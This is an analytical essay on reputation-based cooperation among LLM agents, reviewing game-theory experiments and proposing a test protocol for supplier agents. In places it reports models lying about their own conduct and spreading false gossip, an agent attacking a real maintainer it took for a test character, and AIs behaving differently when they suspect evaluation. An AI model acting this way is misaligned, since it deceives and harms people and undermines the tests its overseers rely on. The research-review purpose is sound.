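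The strategies show more directly whether the agents responded to reputation. One Claude agent from the tenth generation opened by giving 62%. After that it took a weighted average of the donations it could see, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, and added 19 percentage points. If everyone in the chain had given 50%, the recipient would get about 69%. A recipient that had given nothing would get 25%. The strategy clearly responds to reputation, but it shares the main defect of image scoring, because a recipient that had refused a stingy partner would get the same 25% as one that had refused a generous partner.

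In another version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option seemed to help the Claude agents somewhat, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the improvement may have been luck, given how much the runs varied. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. The GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, and their final resources hardly changed.

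The agents also seemed to use the longer histories. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and stopped growing among the Gemini agents. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

These experiments measured success by the agents' final wealth, which depends on how much they gave, not on whom they gave to. Twelve agents that gave everything to everybody would have got the highest possible score. The best evidence of selective giving is that the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the most successful Claude run, but in only two generations of the most successful GPT-4o run.

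### Gossip in five tones

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models would use the kind of gossip that can sustain cooperation in their theory. In their system, ALIGN, a recipient sees what the donor did and then writes a public message about it in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. Every agent can read all the earlier messages before it acts.

In the main experiment, helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Nine agents played 36 rounds. One pair met in each round, so every possible pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gave a discount factor of 0.99. It also included instructions for checking whether a strategy was a subgame perfect equilibrium. Usually the agents believed the game would go on forever, but in some versions they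 knew it would end after round 36.

The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as reasoning models and the rest as chat models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no equilibrium hint | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
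| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 58% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 91% | 0% |

The reasoning models never helped without gossip but helped in 69% to 100% of rounds with it. They almost never helped when they knew which round was the last, as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when incentives don't favor it. That fits GPT-4o mini well, but DeepSeek's chat mode behaved much like the reasoning models, so a model's category only roughly predicts how it will behave.

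Lowering the discount factor gives another check. At 0.1, which is below c/b = 0.2, helping isn't worthwhile even with perfect gossip. At that setting, DeepSeek's thinking mode never helped and o4-mini helped 1% of the time, but Kimi-K2 still helped in 52% of rounds and GPT-4o mini in all of them. GPT-4o mini's high score with gossip is therefore weak evidence that it responds to reputation.

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped, to see whether the others would single out a bad partner. They helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. This is stronger evidence that agents respond to reputation than the overall rates are, since agents that had only become more generous would have kept helping it.

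They also added two colluding agents that always refused, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Agents could compare the gossip with their own experience, and the more capable ones discounted accusations that didn't fit what they had seen.

Two further changes caused more trouble. In one, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, either with an agreed meaning (1 for approval and 0 for a warning) or without one. In the other, recipients wrote messages as before, but donors could also publish true or false reports about their own conduct.

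| Model | Written gossip | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | Written gossip plus donors' reports | Donors' reports that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
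| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% | 90% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that binary signals can't fully replace language, since four models cooperated less with signals than with language even when the signals had an agreed meaning. But with only five runs per model, none of those four differences is large compared with the variation between runs. Agreeing on the meaning had a much clearer effect, raising o4-mini's cooperation rate from 20% to 99%. One o4-mini donor without this agreement explained that it refused because nobody had to read the signal in any particular way, so a good signal might bring it nothing.

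Models inclined to lie did worse when donors reported their own actions. In one run, a Qwen3 donor refused to help in the first round but claimed to have helped, reasoning that nobody could punish it because there was no history yet. This was a mistake because the recipient's message would stay on the public log. Llama 4 Maverick's reports were honest exactly as often as it helped, as we would expect if it always claimed to have helped.

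Some recipients also sent false gossip, though they had nothing obvious to gain. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a donor that had refused it, and a Qwen3 agent publicly condemned one that had helped it. A supplier's agent running on such a model could damage a buyer's reputation just after the buyer did it a favor.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers, six buyers and public reviews, which is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Sellers paid more to produce high-quality products. With DeepSeek's thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. With o4-mini, the share was already 82% without reviews and rose only to 83% with them, so its sellers may have chosen high quality for some other reason.

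### Records in place of verdicts

Tewolde and colleagues found a much weaker effect in CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counting the two Gemini versions as separate models. They prompted each model to maximize its own points.

The models played four games. One was the standard prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decided whether to pay into a pot that grew by half before they shared it. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut the other.

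Tewolde and colleagues compared the four arrangements from their theorem: changing partners with records, repeated play with the same partner, mediators, and contracts. The simpler kind of record covered the partner's last three rounds, and the deeper kind also covered what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it. When play was repeated, agents knew each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

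The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No arrangement | Partner's record | Deeper record | Same partner | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
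| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The average for records was 0.32, but records helped a lot in the trust game and not at all in the traveler's dilemma. A designer should therefore test a supplier's agent on the kind of decision it will face. Early payment looks more like the trust game than like a price war, so records are more likely to help the purchasing agent.

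Agents scored lower with deeper records than with simple ones in all four games, although in theory deeper records make it easier to punish the right agents. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good. The prompt listed each past move by a code such as A0 or A1, and nested the histories of earlier partners inside the history of the current one. Vallinder and Hughes's agents did better with more history, but that history was a single chain of at most three donations, written in plain sentences.

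The models used the records to avoid bad partners, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against those that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Taken at face value, this means a buyer would do better with no record than with a good one.

But that comparison is flawed because partners in CoopEval had no history only in the first round, before anyone had met a defector. By the time a partner had a good record, the agent judging it had often had bad experiences with others, and might have treated a newcomer worse too. To find out whether a good record helps, an experimenter would have to introduce newcomers in later rounds.

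The models' written reasoning fits the view that bad experiences made them cautious. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify this reasoning and found uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of cases where agents saw records. Agents occasionally mentioned repaying good or bad conduct in kind when they kept the same partner, but not when they changed partners.

### Why the two results differ

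ALIGN gave its agents a far stronger reason to help than CoopEval did. With a discount factor of 0.99 and everyone else helping only those with clean records, helping is worth about 198 times what an agent gives up by helping once, while refusing is worth nothing. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with other cooperators expects 10 points, and one that defects and then faces nothing but defection expects 7. That 3-point difference is only three times what an agent gives up by cooperating once.

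This can't be the whole explanation. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5, helping was worth only twice its cost, but o4-mini still helped in 97% of rounds and DeepSeek's thinking mode in 80%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell to 1%, so weaker incentives matter for some models. In CoopEval, a longer expected game didn't help. With simple records in the prisoner's dilemma, the score fell from 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70% to 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%.

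The prompts also differed. Both papers told agents to pursue their own interests and warned them that others might react to their actions. But ALIGN called the two actions "cooperate" and "defect", and told agents to judge from the gossip whether their partner was trustworthy. CoopEval used neutral codes and left agents to interpret the history themselves. ALIGN's advice about equilibria matters less, since the paper's two best reasoning models cooperated just as much without it.

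A verdict also gives the observer an interpretation of past behavior. An ALIGN agent might read that a donor was generous and deserved support, whereas a CoopEval agent had to decide for itself whether a past defection was selfish or justified, and guess whether others would see it the same way. The experiment with binary signals suggests that a shared interpretation matters, because most of the models cooperated far less when a 1 or a 0 had no agreed meaning.

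Finally, ALIGN's ordinary agents all ran on the same model, so each could expect the others to reason much as it did. CoopEval mixed six models, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that a few uncooperative players could spoil everyone's interactions. When agents kept the same partner, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in a simulation where higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run that simulation for records, so nobody knows whether scores with records would have risen as much.

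Shared verdicts and uniform populations seem the most likely causes, but the two studies used different models and games, so comparing them can't confirm this. Zhu and colleagues would need to mix models, replace the gossip with coded histories and give the actions neutral names. Tewolde and colleagues would need to run populations of a single model and let players publish verdicts. Either group could then test all eight combinations of verdicts or histories, one model or several, and loaded or neutral names, while keeping the payoffs and the set of models fixed. If cooperation collapsed only in mixed populations, for example, better records wouldn't prevent the collapse.

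The answer matters to the purchasing agent because its market looks more like CoopEval's. Its suppliers will use different models, and many will see payment logs rather than agreed verdicts.

### Being cooperative and being responsive

Several other experiments from 2026 help separate general cooperativeness from a response to reputation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with five families of models, playing with either fixed or changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. The Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions. When partners changed, the Gemma model's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and the Phi model's rose from 28% to 50%. A supplier using that Qwen model would cooperate just as much with a buyer that cheated everybody else.

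*SODE* (2026) found that models cooperated more with partners that had higher reputation scores, and that reputation made a larger difference for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned ones. It also tested whether agents protect their own reputations. Making an agent's actions public increased cooperation by 0.116 among reasoning models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.039 among instruction-tuned models. An agent might respond to others' reputations without protecting its own, or the reverse. For the purchasing agent, only the suppliers' response to its reputation matters.

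Agents may also simply copy what they see. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gave models one-off decisions about how to allocate points, and controlled exactly what history they saw. When the models could keep points for themselves, past interactions changed the choices of 11 of 15 models by about 3.5 to 8 points. The best explanation was that agents copied the behavior they had observed and extended it to strangers with the same group label. When a model could keep track of a partner's individual reputation, that reputation overrode this effect.

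If a test shows an agent a history full of generosity and the agent then becomes generous, the result is ambiguous. The agent may be rewarding its partner, or it may have concluded that generosity is normal in that setting.

### A test protocol

Suppose the purchasing agent's designer wants to know whether a supplier's AI agent would treat a buyer better because the buyer had paid other suppliers early. The designer sets up a copy of the supplier's agent, with its usual instructions if possible, and gives it a single decision about a new buyer. The buyer wants a rush order that would cost the supplier 1 and be worth 3 to the buyer.

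Only the buyer's past treatment of others changes between trials, while its size, wealth and order stay the same. In a third of the trials, it paid several small suppliers early when they were short of cash. In another third, it refused to pay the same suppliers early in the same circumstances. In the rest, it has no record. The two records should be equally long and detailed, and should describe the acts without praising or condemning them.

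The buyer also gets a new alias each time, with no company name, model name or group label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* found that a label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism when the models could allocate points without losing anything themselves. Hiding the buyer's identity also prevents the supplier's agent from repaying an old favor, which would be direct reciprocity.

The table gives invented results for three suppliers' agents.

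| Supplier | Helps a buyer that paid others early | Helps a buyer with no record | Helps a buyer that refused others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fir | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Hazel | 45% | 60% | 10% |

Elm is the most helpful but gives buyers no reason to treat anyone else well. With Fir, a buyer known for paying early gets help 60 percentage points more often than one known for refusing. A favor is worth 3, so this adds 1.8 on average each time the buyer needs one. If each early payment costs 1 and affects one later favor, paying early is worthwhile when the difference is more than a third, which is the c/b threshold in the theory.

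Hazel shows the pattern that CoopEval seemed to find. It helps buyers 35 percentage points more often if they paid early than if they refused, which is just enough to cover the cost of paying early. But it helps buyers with no record most often. If this result held up, the purchasing agent would do best to keep Hazel from seeing its dealings with other suppliers.

A few extra trials can rule out other explanations:

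- **Copying.** Show the supplier's agent the same early payments, but made by a different buyer that isn't asking for anything. If it becomes just as helpful to the new buyer, it is following the local custom, and the purchasing agent's own record adds nothing.
- **Self-protection.** Compare a free favor with an order on credit. A supplier that looks at the record only before giving credit is probably trying to predict whether it will get paid. If it also denies favors to buyers that mistreated others, it is doing more than protecting itself.
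- **Concern for its own image.** Tell the agent in half the trials that other buyers will see its decision, and in the other half that nobody will. A response that disappears in private won't help in dealings that nobody else can see.
- **Justified refusals.** Include a buyer that refused to pay a known cheat early. If the supplier's agent judges like an image scorer, it will hold this refusal against the buyer.

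The designer also needs enough trials. If the agent helps 70% of buyers with one record and 50% of those with another, 200 trials of each give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference. With 20 trials of each, the margin is about 30 points, so a 20-point difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating an identical prompt doesn't help much if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the trials should vary the wording, the products and the order of the facts.

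The trials should look like the agent's normal work, with emails and invoices instead of payoff tables. A model may have seen many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma in training, and it may act differently if it suspects a test. If the supplier's agent passes, the designer can run a longer trial with several suppliers whose agents use different models, including some agents that never help anyone. That would show whether a good record still gets an agent better treatment when its partners have had bad experiences with others. CoopEval's agents did poorly in that situation.

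The results apply only to the model and instructions that the designer tested. The experiments above cover models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suppliers may already use newer ones. The test is worth repeating whenever a major supplier changes its agent, since a few hundred short decisions cost little compared with a year of early payments.

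## Allow for a stronger observer not yet met

A designer can test how a supplier's agent responds to a buyer's record, but can't test a party that hasn't appeared yet. For example, a large retailer may one day become the manufacturer's biggest customer. Its agent could then squeeze the manufacturer as easily as the purchasing agent can squeeze the small supplier, and it might first look up how the manufacturer treated weaker firms.

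Some writers think this gives the strong a general reason to treat the weak well, even when the weak cannot repay them or retaliate. They usually discuss civilizations rather than firms.

### A chain of ever stronger parties

Imagine a series of civilizations, each much stronger than the one before. Civilization B discovers A, which is too weak to resist it. If B is selfish, B gets 3 and A gets 0. If B is kind, both get 2. Later C discovers B and has the same choice, then D discovers C, and so on.

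This is a form of the donation game, since a stronger civilization that is kind gives up 1 and the weaker one gains 2. If everyone is selfish, a civilization in the middle of the chain gets 3 from its dealings with the one below and 0 from the one above. If everyone is kind, it gets 2 from each, or 4 in total. Only the strongest civilization, which has nobody above it, does better when everyone is selfish.

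Suppose each civilization treats the one below it as that one treated the next one down, and let p be the probability that a stronger civilization turns up. Kindness is then worth 2 + 2p and selfishness is worth 3, so kindness pays if

p ≥ 1/2

The stronger civilization may not know what happened. If it finds out with probability q, and is kind when it doesn't know, a selfish civilization can expect 3 + 2p(1 − q). Kindness then pays if

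pq ≥ 1/2

The condition is the same if the stronger civilization is selfish toward those it knows nothing about, because that lowers the value of kindness and selfishness equally. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, then pq is 0.45, so selfishness is slightly better.

The threshold of one-half is c/b for these payoffs. For the purchasing agent, whose early payment costs 1 and might earn a favor worth 3 from the retailer, the threshold is one-third. The retailer's favor doesn't have to justify early payment by itself. When the other suppliers had only a one-in-three chance of hearing about the payment, its expected return fell 0.5 short of its cost. A chance of more than one in six that the retailer will appear, find out and return the favor makes up the difference.

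A smaller chance is enough when more is at stake. If bad treatment by a stronger civilization would mean a loss of 100 instead of 2, pq needs to be only 1%. This makes the argument more powerful but also easier to abuse, since almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile if the imagined observer is strong enough.

### Would the strong carry out the threat?

The arrangement isn't subgame perfect if observers look only at the last act, even though a selfish civilization always has something to fear from the next one.

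Let p be 0.8, let everyone see everything, and suppose B has exploited A. C is supposed to exploit B in return. If it does, it gets 3, but D will see a selfish act and exploit C. If C is kind to B, it gets 2 now and can expect 1.6 from D, for a total of 3.6. So C is kind to B. B can foresee this, so it expects 4.6 from exploiting A and 3.6 from being kind.

Image scoring has the same defect. C is willing to punish only if p is at most one-half, while the threat of punishment deters B only if p is at least one-half. The rule therefore meets both conditions only when p is exactly one-half. If p is higher, the rule is still an equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one.

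A rule that excuses justified harshness, such as simple standing, fixes this. C can then take 3 from B and still count on D's kindness, for a total of 4.6, compared with 3.6 if it is kind to B. B should therefore expect punishment, and the arrangement is subgame perfect whenever p is at least one-half.

However, observers now need to know much more. To judge C, D has to know whether B deserved what C did to it, which depends on what B did to A and whether A deserved that. Suppose every civilization in a long chain has been selfish. B was wrong to exploit A, so C was right to exploit B, so D was wrong to exploit C, and so on. An observer who sees only the last few acts sees selfishness throughout and can't tell whether it has met a wrongdoer or an enforcer.

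D may also have to rely on C for the history, and C has every reason to claim that B deserved what it got.

### The same problem between generations

Economists have studied a similar chain in dealings between generations. The young can give the old what they need, but by the time the young grow old, the people they supported have died, so their reward has to come from the next generation. Peter Hammond's work in 1975 started a large literature on how a chain of rewards and penalties can sustain such help, and in 1986 Jacques Crémer wrote about how this applies to organizations whose members come and go.

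Members close to retirement have little left to lose, much like a civilization that doubts there is anyone above it. An organization can deal with this by expecting nothing from members in their last few periods and penalizing only younger members who shirk. Younger members still cooperate, because if they shirked they would lose the benefits for the rest of their careers.

These arrangements require newcomers to know the past. In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) found that even mild limits on this knowledge rule out help from the young to the old, unless people randomize. Bhaskar's working paper *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* covers the case where each person sees only a finite number of earlier transfers.

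Cooperation in the chain of civilizations fails if memory is short. Suppose each civilization can see only the three acts before its own. The next civilization up won't see the oldest of those three, so its response can't depend on that act, and nobody has a reason to take it into account. Everyone therefore uses only the last two acts. But by the next civilization's turn, the older of those two is three acts back, so that civilization won't use it, and nobody has a reason to use it now. The same reasoning rules out the last act, so nobody responds to anything and everyone is selfish.

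Randomizing avoids this by making civilizations indifferent between kindness and selfishness, as in Takahashi's equilibrium with first-order records. For example, if p = 0.8, both are worth 3.6 when each civilization is always kind to one that was kind, and kind 37.5% of the time to one that was selfish.

Bhaskar shows that such equilibria break down if everyone's preferences vary slightly at random. A civilization that enjoys exploitation a little more than average will exploit others regardless of their record, and one that enjoys it a little less will always be kind. Because conduct no longer depends on the record, a good record is worth nothing, and the only outcome that survives is that nobody helps. *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) also finds that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when newcomers see only recent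 history.

A trusted registry could avoid the problem without storing every act. It would need only an up-to-date label of good or bad for each party, since the label already reflects everything that came before. But somebody would have to keep the registry accurate, and the strongest party would be well placed to tamper with it.

### Versions that need no meeting

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good reportedly proposed a "meta-golden rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. It is unclear what anyone gains by following the rule if the superiors never appear, so several writers have looked for a reason to follow it that doesn't depend on meeting them.

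The superiors may already be watching. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) considers civilizations advanced enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors. The simulators might also live in a simulation, and there could be many such levels. Simulators can see everything in the worlds they run, so q is 1. If nobody can be sure of living at the basement level, which no one is simulating, everyone has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the basement civilization may then have a reason to behave ethically, which strengthens everyone else's reason to do so.

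Bostrom presents this as speculation, and his estimate makes it less compelling. He suggests dividing confidence about equally among three possibilities, only one of which is that nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. That makes the chance of being in one about a third, which is too low to justify kindness given the payoffs in the chain, even if all simulators reward it. A third would be enough if people lost at least three times as much from bad treatment by the simulators as from being kind. But we know almost nothing about what simulators would want, and Bostrom thinks the possibility should have little effect on anyone's plans.

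An AI has better grounds for suspicion, since developers really do test AI systems in simulated settings. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this point in a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, which updates an earlier letter by James Miller and others. An AI that seems able to destroy humanity without risk to itself might be in a test of its intentions, and its designers would probably have run a very large number of such tests. If there were nine tests for every real case and the AI couldn't tell them apart, it should put the chance of a test at 90%. At those odds, kindness is the better choice if the designers reward it.

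Suspecting a simulation can also make an agent behave worse. Mythos 5 decided that a real software maintainer was a character in an exercise and kept attacking the project. The argument restrains an agent only if it thinks its simulators care how it treats others in the simulation.

Chakrabarti also asks the AI to consider agents it may create. An AI that spreads through space can't fully control its distant offshoots, because no signal travels faster than light. Their goals may drift from its own, and they may become stronger than it is. By sparing its own creators, the AI might help establish a norm that later protects it from them.

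A stranger thought experiment is about which AIs humanity could accept as successors. A civilization that fears its own AI could simulate the evolution of another civilization and hand its own world over to the simulated one. If every civilization did this, each would give up one world and gain another, which might be better for all of them than a 10% risk of extinction.

A selfish civilization would keep its own world and take a second one. To prevent this, simulators would check whether a simulated civilization was willing to hand over control in the same way, and release it only if it was. If one in ten passed, finding a suitable civilization would take about ten times the resources.

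A civilization considering this offer can't be sure whether it is outside the simulation, deciding whom to release, or inside one, being tested. Suppose it would lose 1 unit of value by handing over its world if it is outside, and gain 4 if it is inside. It should be generous if the chance of being inside is above 20%. But this assumes that the simulators can recognize a civilization that only pretends to be generous. Predicting what an alien society would do with real power seems about as hard as predicting what an AI would do with it, so the offer is not a practical substitute for making AI safe.

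Another argument doesn't rely on simulations. Civilizations too far apart to affect each other could still reason about which norms most thinking beings would accept. Decision theorists call this kind of cooperation acausal because neither side's conduct causes the other's. A plausible candidate is the norm of asking for consent before crossing someone's boundary, whether by entering a home or settling another civilization's region of space.

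This looks circular if each civilization follows the norm only because the others would. A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows that it need not be. Let x mean "we all follow the norm", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Suppose each civilization follows the norm if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true. Together, their policies guarantee that

□(□x → x) → x

Suppose there is a proof of x. It can easily be turned into a proof of the weaker statement □x → x, and finding that proof leads every civilization to follow the norm. So if x is provable, x is true. This short argument is itself a proof of □x → x, which is all the policies require, so every civilization follows the norm.

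The lemma applies only to agents that know enough about each other's policies to prove things about them. It also works for any norm, including a cruel one, so it can't show that the strong will choose to protect the weak. Even sympathetic writers don't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

### Testing how an AI treats weaker agents

People deciding how far to trust a powerful AI are in a position like D's, since they may want to know how it treats those it has power over. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test for this, named after shepherds, who protect their flocks but sometimes have to kill an animal. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

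In the main example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down, and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the home runs and has no instructions about the other three. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or leave the toy broken because repairs take time. Testers would also ask it to justify what it did.

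The formal version scores the AI from 0 to 1 on four measures: how much it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how much it controls them, how much it cares for them without benefiting itself, and how highly it ranks its own survival. To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, and its score for care must fall between two limits.

So an AI that scored 0.9 for care and 0.1 on everything else would fail, and one that exploited weaker agents while caring for them moderately could pass. This makes sense if the aim is to detect an AI that has begun to treat others as humans treat animals, which Bouneffouf and colleagues regard as a potentially dangerous threshold. But they also expect an AI that passes to avoid "domesticating" humans, and they raise the idea of certifying AIs as Shepherd-compliant. The scores don't support that use, and none of them measures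 moral justification, which the test's description treats as crucial.

The household would still suit a simpler test. An experimenter could vary how much reward the robot loses by helping the toy and record the largest loss it accepts. The experimenter could then repeat the trials when the robot believes nobody will check, to see whether its kindness depends on being observed.

### Where the argument is weakest

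The argument gives an agent no reason to be kind if the agent is sure it is the strongest. If ten civilizations each know their rank, kindness unravels from the strongest down to the second weakest, just as help does in a donation game with a known last round.

Uncertainty about rank prevents this. If none of the ten knows its place, the nine that have met a weaker civilization can each put the chance of a stronger one at 8/9. That is well above one-half, so all nine are kind, including the strongest, which is mistaken about its position. But a civilization that explores for a long time without finding anyone stronger will become more confident that it is the strongest, and will have less reason to be kind. Once the others expect this, they have less reason to be kind too.

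Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, just as universal refusal is in the donation game. Nearly all civilizations would be better off in the kind equilibrium, and some proponents expect them to move there for that reason, but the first few to convert would lose by it. If a share f of stronger civilizations follow the rule and the rest are always selfish, kindness is worthwhile only when pf is at least one-half. At p = 0.8, f must be at least 62.5%. The strongest civilization, which could do most to spread the rule, is the only one that does better without it.

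It is also unclear who counts as weaker. If animals count, humanity's record is poor, and a stronger party that excused justified harshness might feel entitled to treat humans badly. Chakrabarti admits that humans have not always treated weaker forms of life well, but points out that many people have opposed factory farming and that societies have spent centuries trying to end slavery. Whether that helps depends on whether the stronger party judges humanity as a whole or judges people individually.

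An agent could improve its record by drawing the line for who counts just below itself. But a stronger party could do the same and exclude the agent, which is a reason to draw the line generously, up to a point. A civilization with power over five weaker ones gives up 5 by being kind to all of them, but in the chain a stronger party's kindness is worth only 2. For kindness to all five to be worthwhile, either the stakes must be higher or the civilization must give up less, for example by leaving the weak alone instead of supporting them.

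Stronger parties may also want something other than kindness. Let r be the share that are kind only to those who were kind, and s the share that are kind only to those who were selfish, while the rest ignore the record. The condition becomes

pq(r − s) ≥ 1/2

If r and s are equal, the argument has no force, however likely it is that a stronger party exists. Chakrabarti speculates that aliens watching Earth might object to an AI that transformed planets and stars, but accepts that the AI couldn't know how they would interpret such projects without asking them.

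One reason to think r is larger than s is that anyone who fears a stronger party would benefit from a norm that protects the weak, whereas few would benefit from one that rewards exploitation. This is only weak evidence about what a particular stronger party wants, because even harmful rules can be stable once everyone enforces them, and observers could in principle demand anything.

The purchasing agent's designer has an easier task with the retailer because it already has suppliers. If the retailer pays them late and favors those that squeeze their own suppliers hardest, early payment could count against the manufacturer. If the retailer favors firms that treat small suppliers well, the designer can give it a positive value in the agent's calculation, scaled down by the chance that it never becomes a customer or never looks at the record.

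## Decide when any policy could be punished by someone

The retailer leaves clues about what it wants, but a designer can also imagine observers that leave none. A future customer might refuse to deal with firms that pay suppliers early, or with firms that don't. The designer can just as easily imagine an observer that penalizes any other policy.

The fact that someone could punish any given policy does not by itself give the designer a reason to change anything, because it is equally true of all policies. Decision theorists and learning theorists have proved more specific versions, which show what an observer has to know to punish a policy and how much worse off it can make the agent.

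### Penalties for a way of reasoning

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an act, given what an agent believes and wants. Philosophers often compare decision theories using Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A visibly contains $1,000, and box B is closed. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise left B empty.

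Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act that would be the best news. Taking only B is a sign that B is full, so they do that and nearly always get $1 million. Followers of causal decision theory choose the act with the best effects. Nothing they do now can change what is in B, so they take both boxes and nearly always get just $1,000.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper thought that taking both boxes was rational anyway. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, quotes their explanation that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis agreed with them but admitted that this wouldn't persuade an opponent. He imagined a predictor who announces she will reward whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. If people believe her, making that choice becomes evidence that they'll get the million, which makes it rational by those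 same standards. A choice can't be both rational and irrational by the same standards, so she can't do what she announced and could reward such irrationality only by surprise.

An agent can weigh an announced penalty for an act much as it weighs the act's other consequences. If a customer says it will drop any firm that pays suppliers early, the firm's purchasing agent can account for that loss and may decide to stop paying early. It can't account for a penalty it doesn't know about, and changing its acts won't help if the penalty is for how it reasons.

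Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a third theory. Its followers ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best result, and they take only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for any theory, some observer could penalize its followers. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of evidential decision theory, which would penalize everyone else for how they reason. She could also give it only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would penalize the others for what they would do in a different situation. Even always picking the alphabetically first option does well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow that rule.

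Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such cases show which decision theory is better. They prefer to compare theories on fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, since the predictor cares which boxes people take, not why they take them.

### Traps that look fair

An observer can defeat a theory even while offering everyone the same terms. Suppose an agent may take one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. Beforehand, the observer simulated a follower of some theory T and put the money in the box it was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the one with the lowest number.

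A real follower of T wins only if it takes the box its simulated twin was least likely to take, so its chance is at most 10%. It reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes are then equally likely to be chosen, so the tie puts the money in box 1. Followers of other theories can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. A follower of T can work it out too, but if that led it to take box 1, its twin would have done the same and the money would be in another box.

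Someone could set this trap for an AI agent in practice, because anyone with a copy of the agent's model can simulate the agent. A trading platform could run the purchasing agent's model, find the delivery slot it is least likely to book, and offer a discount on that slot. Buyers using other models could find the discount more easily.

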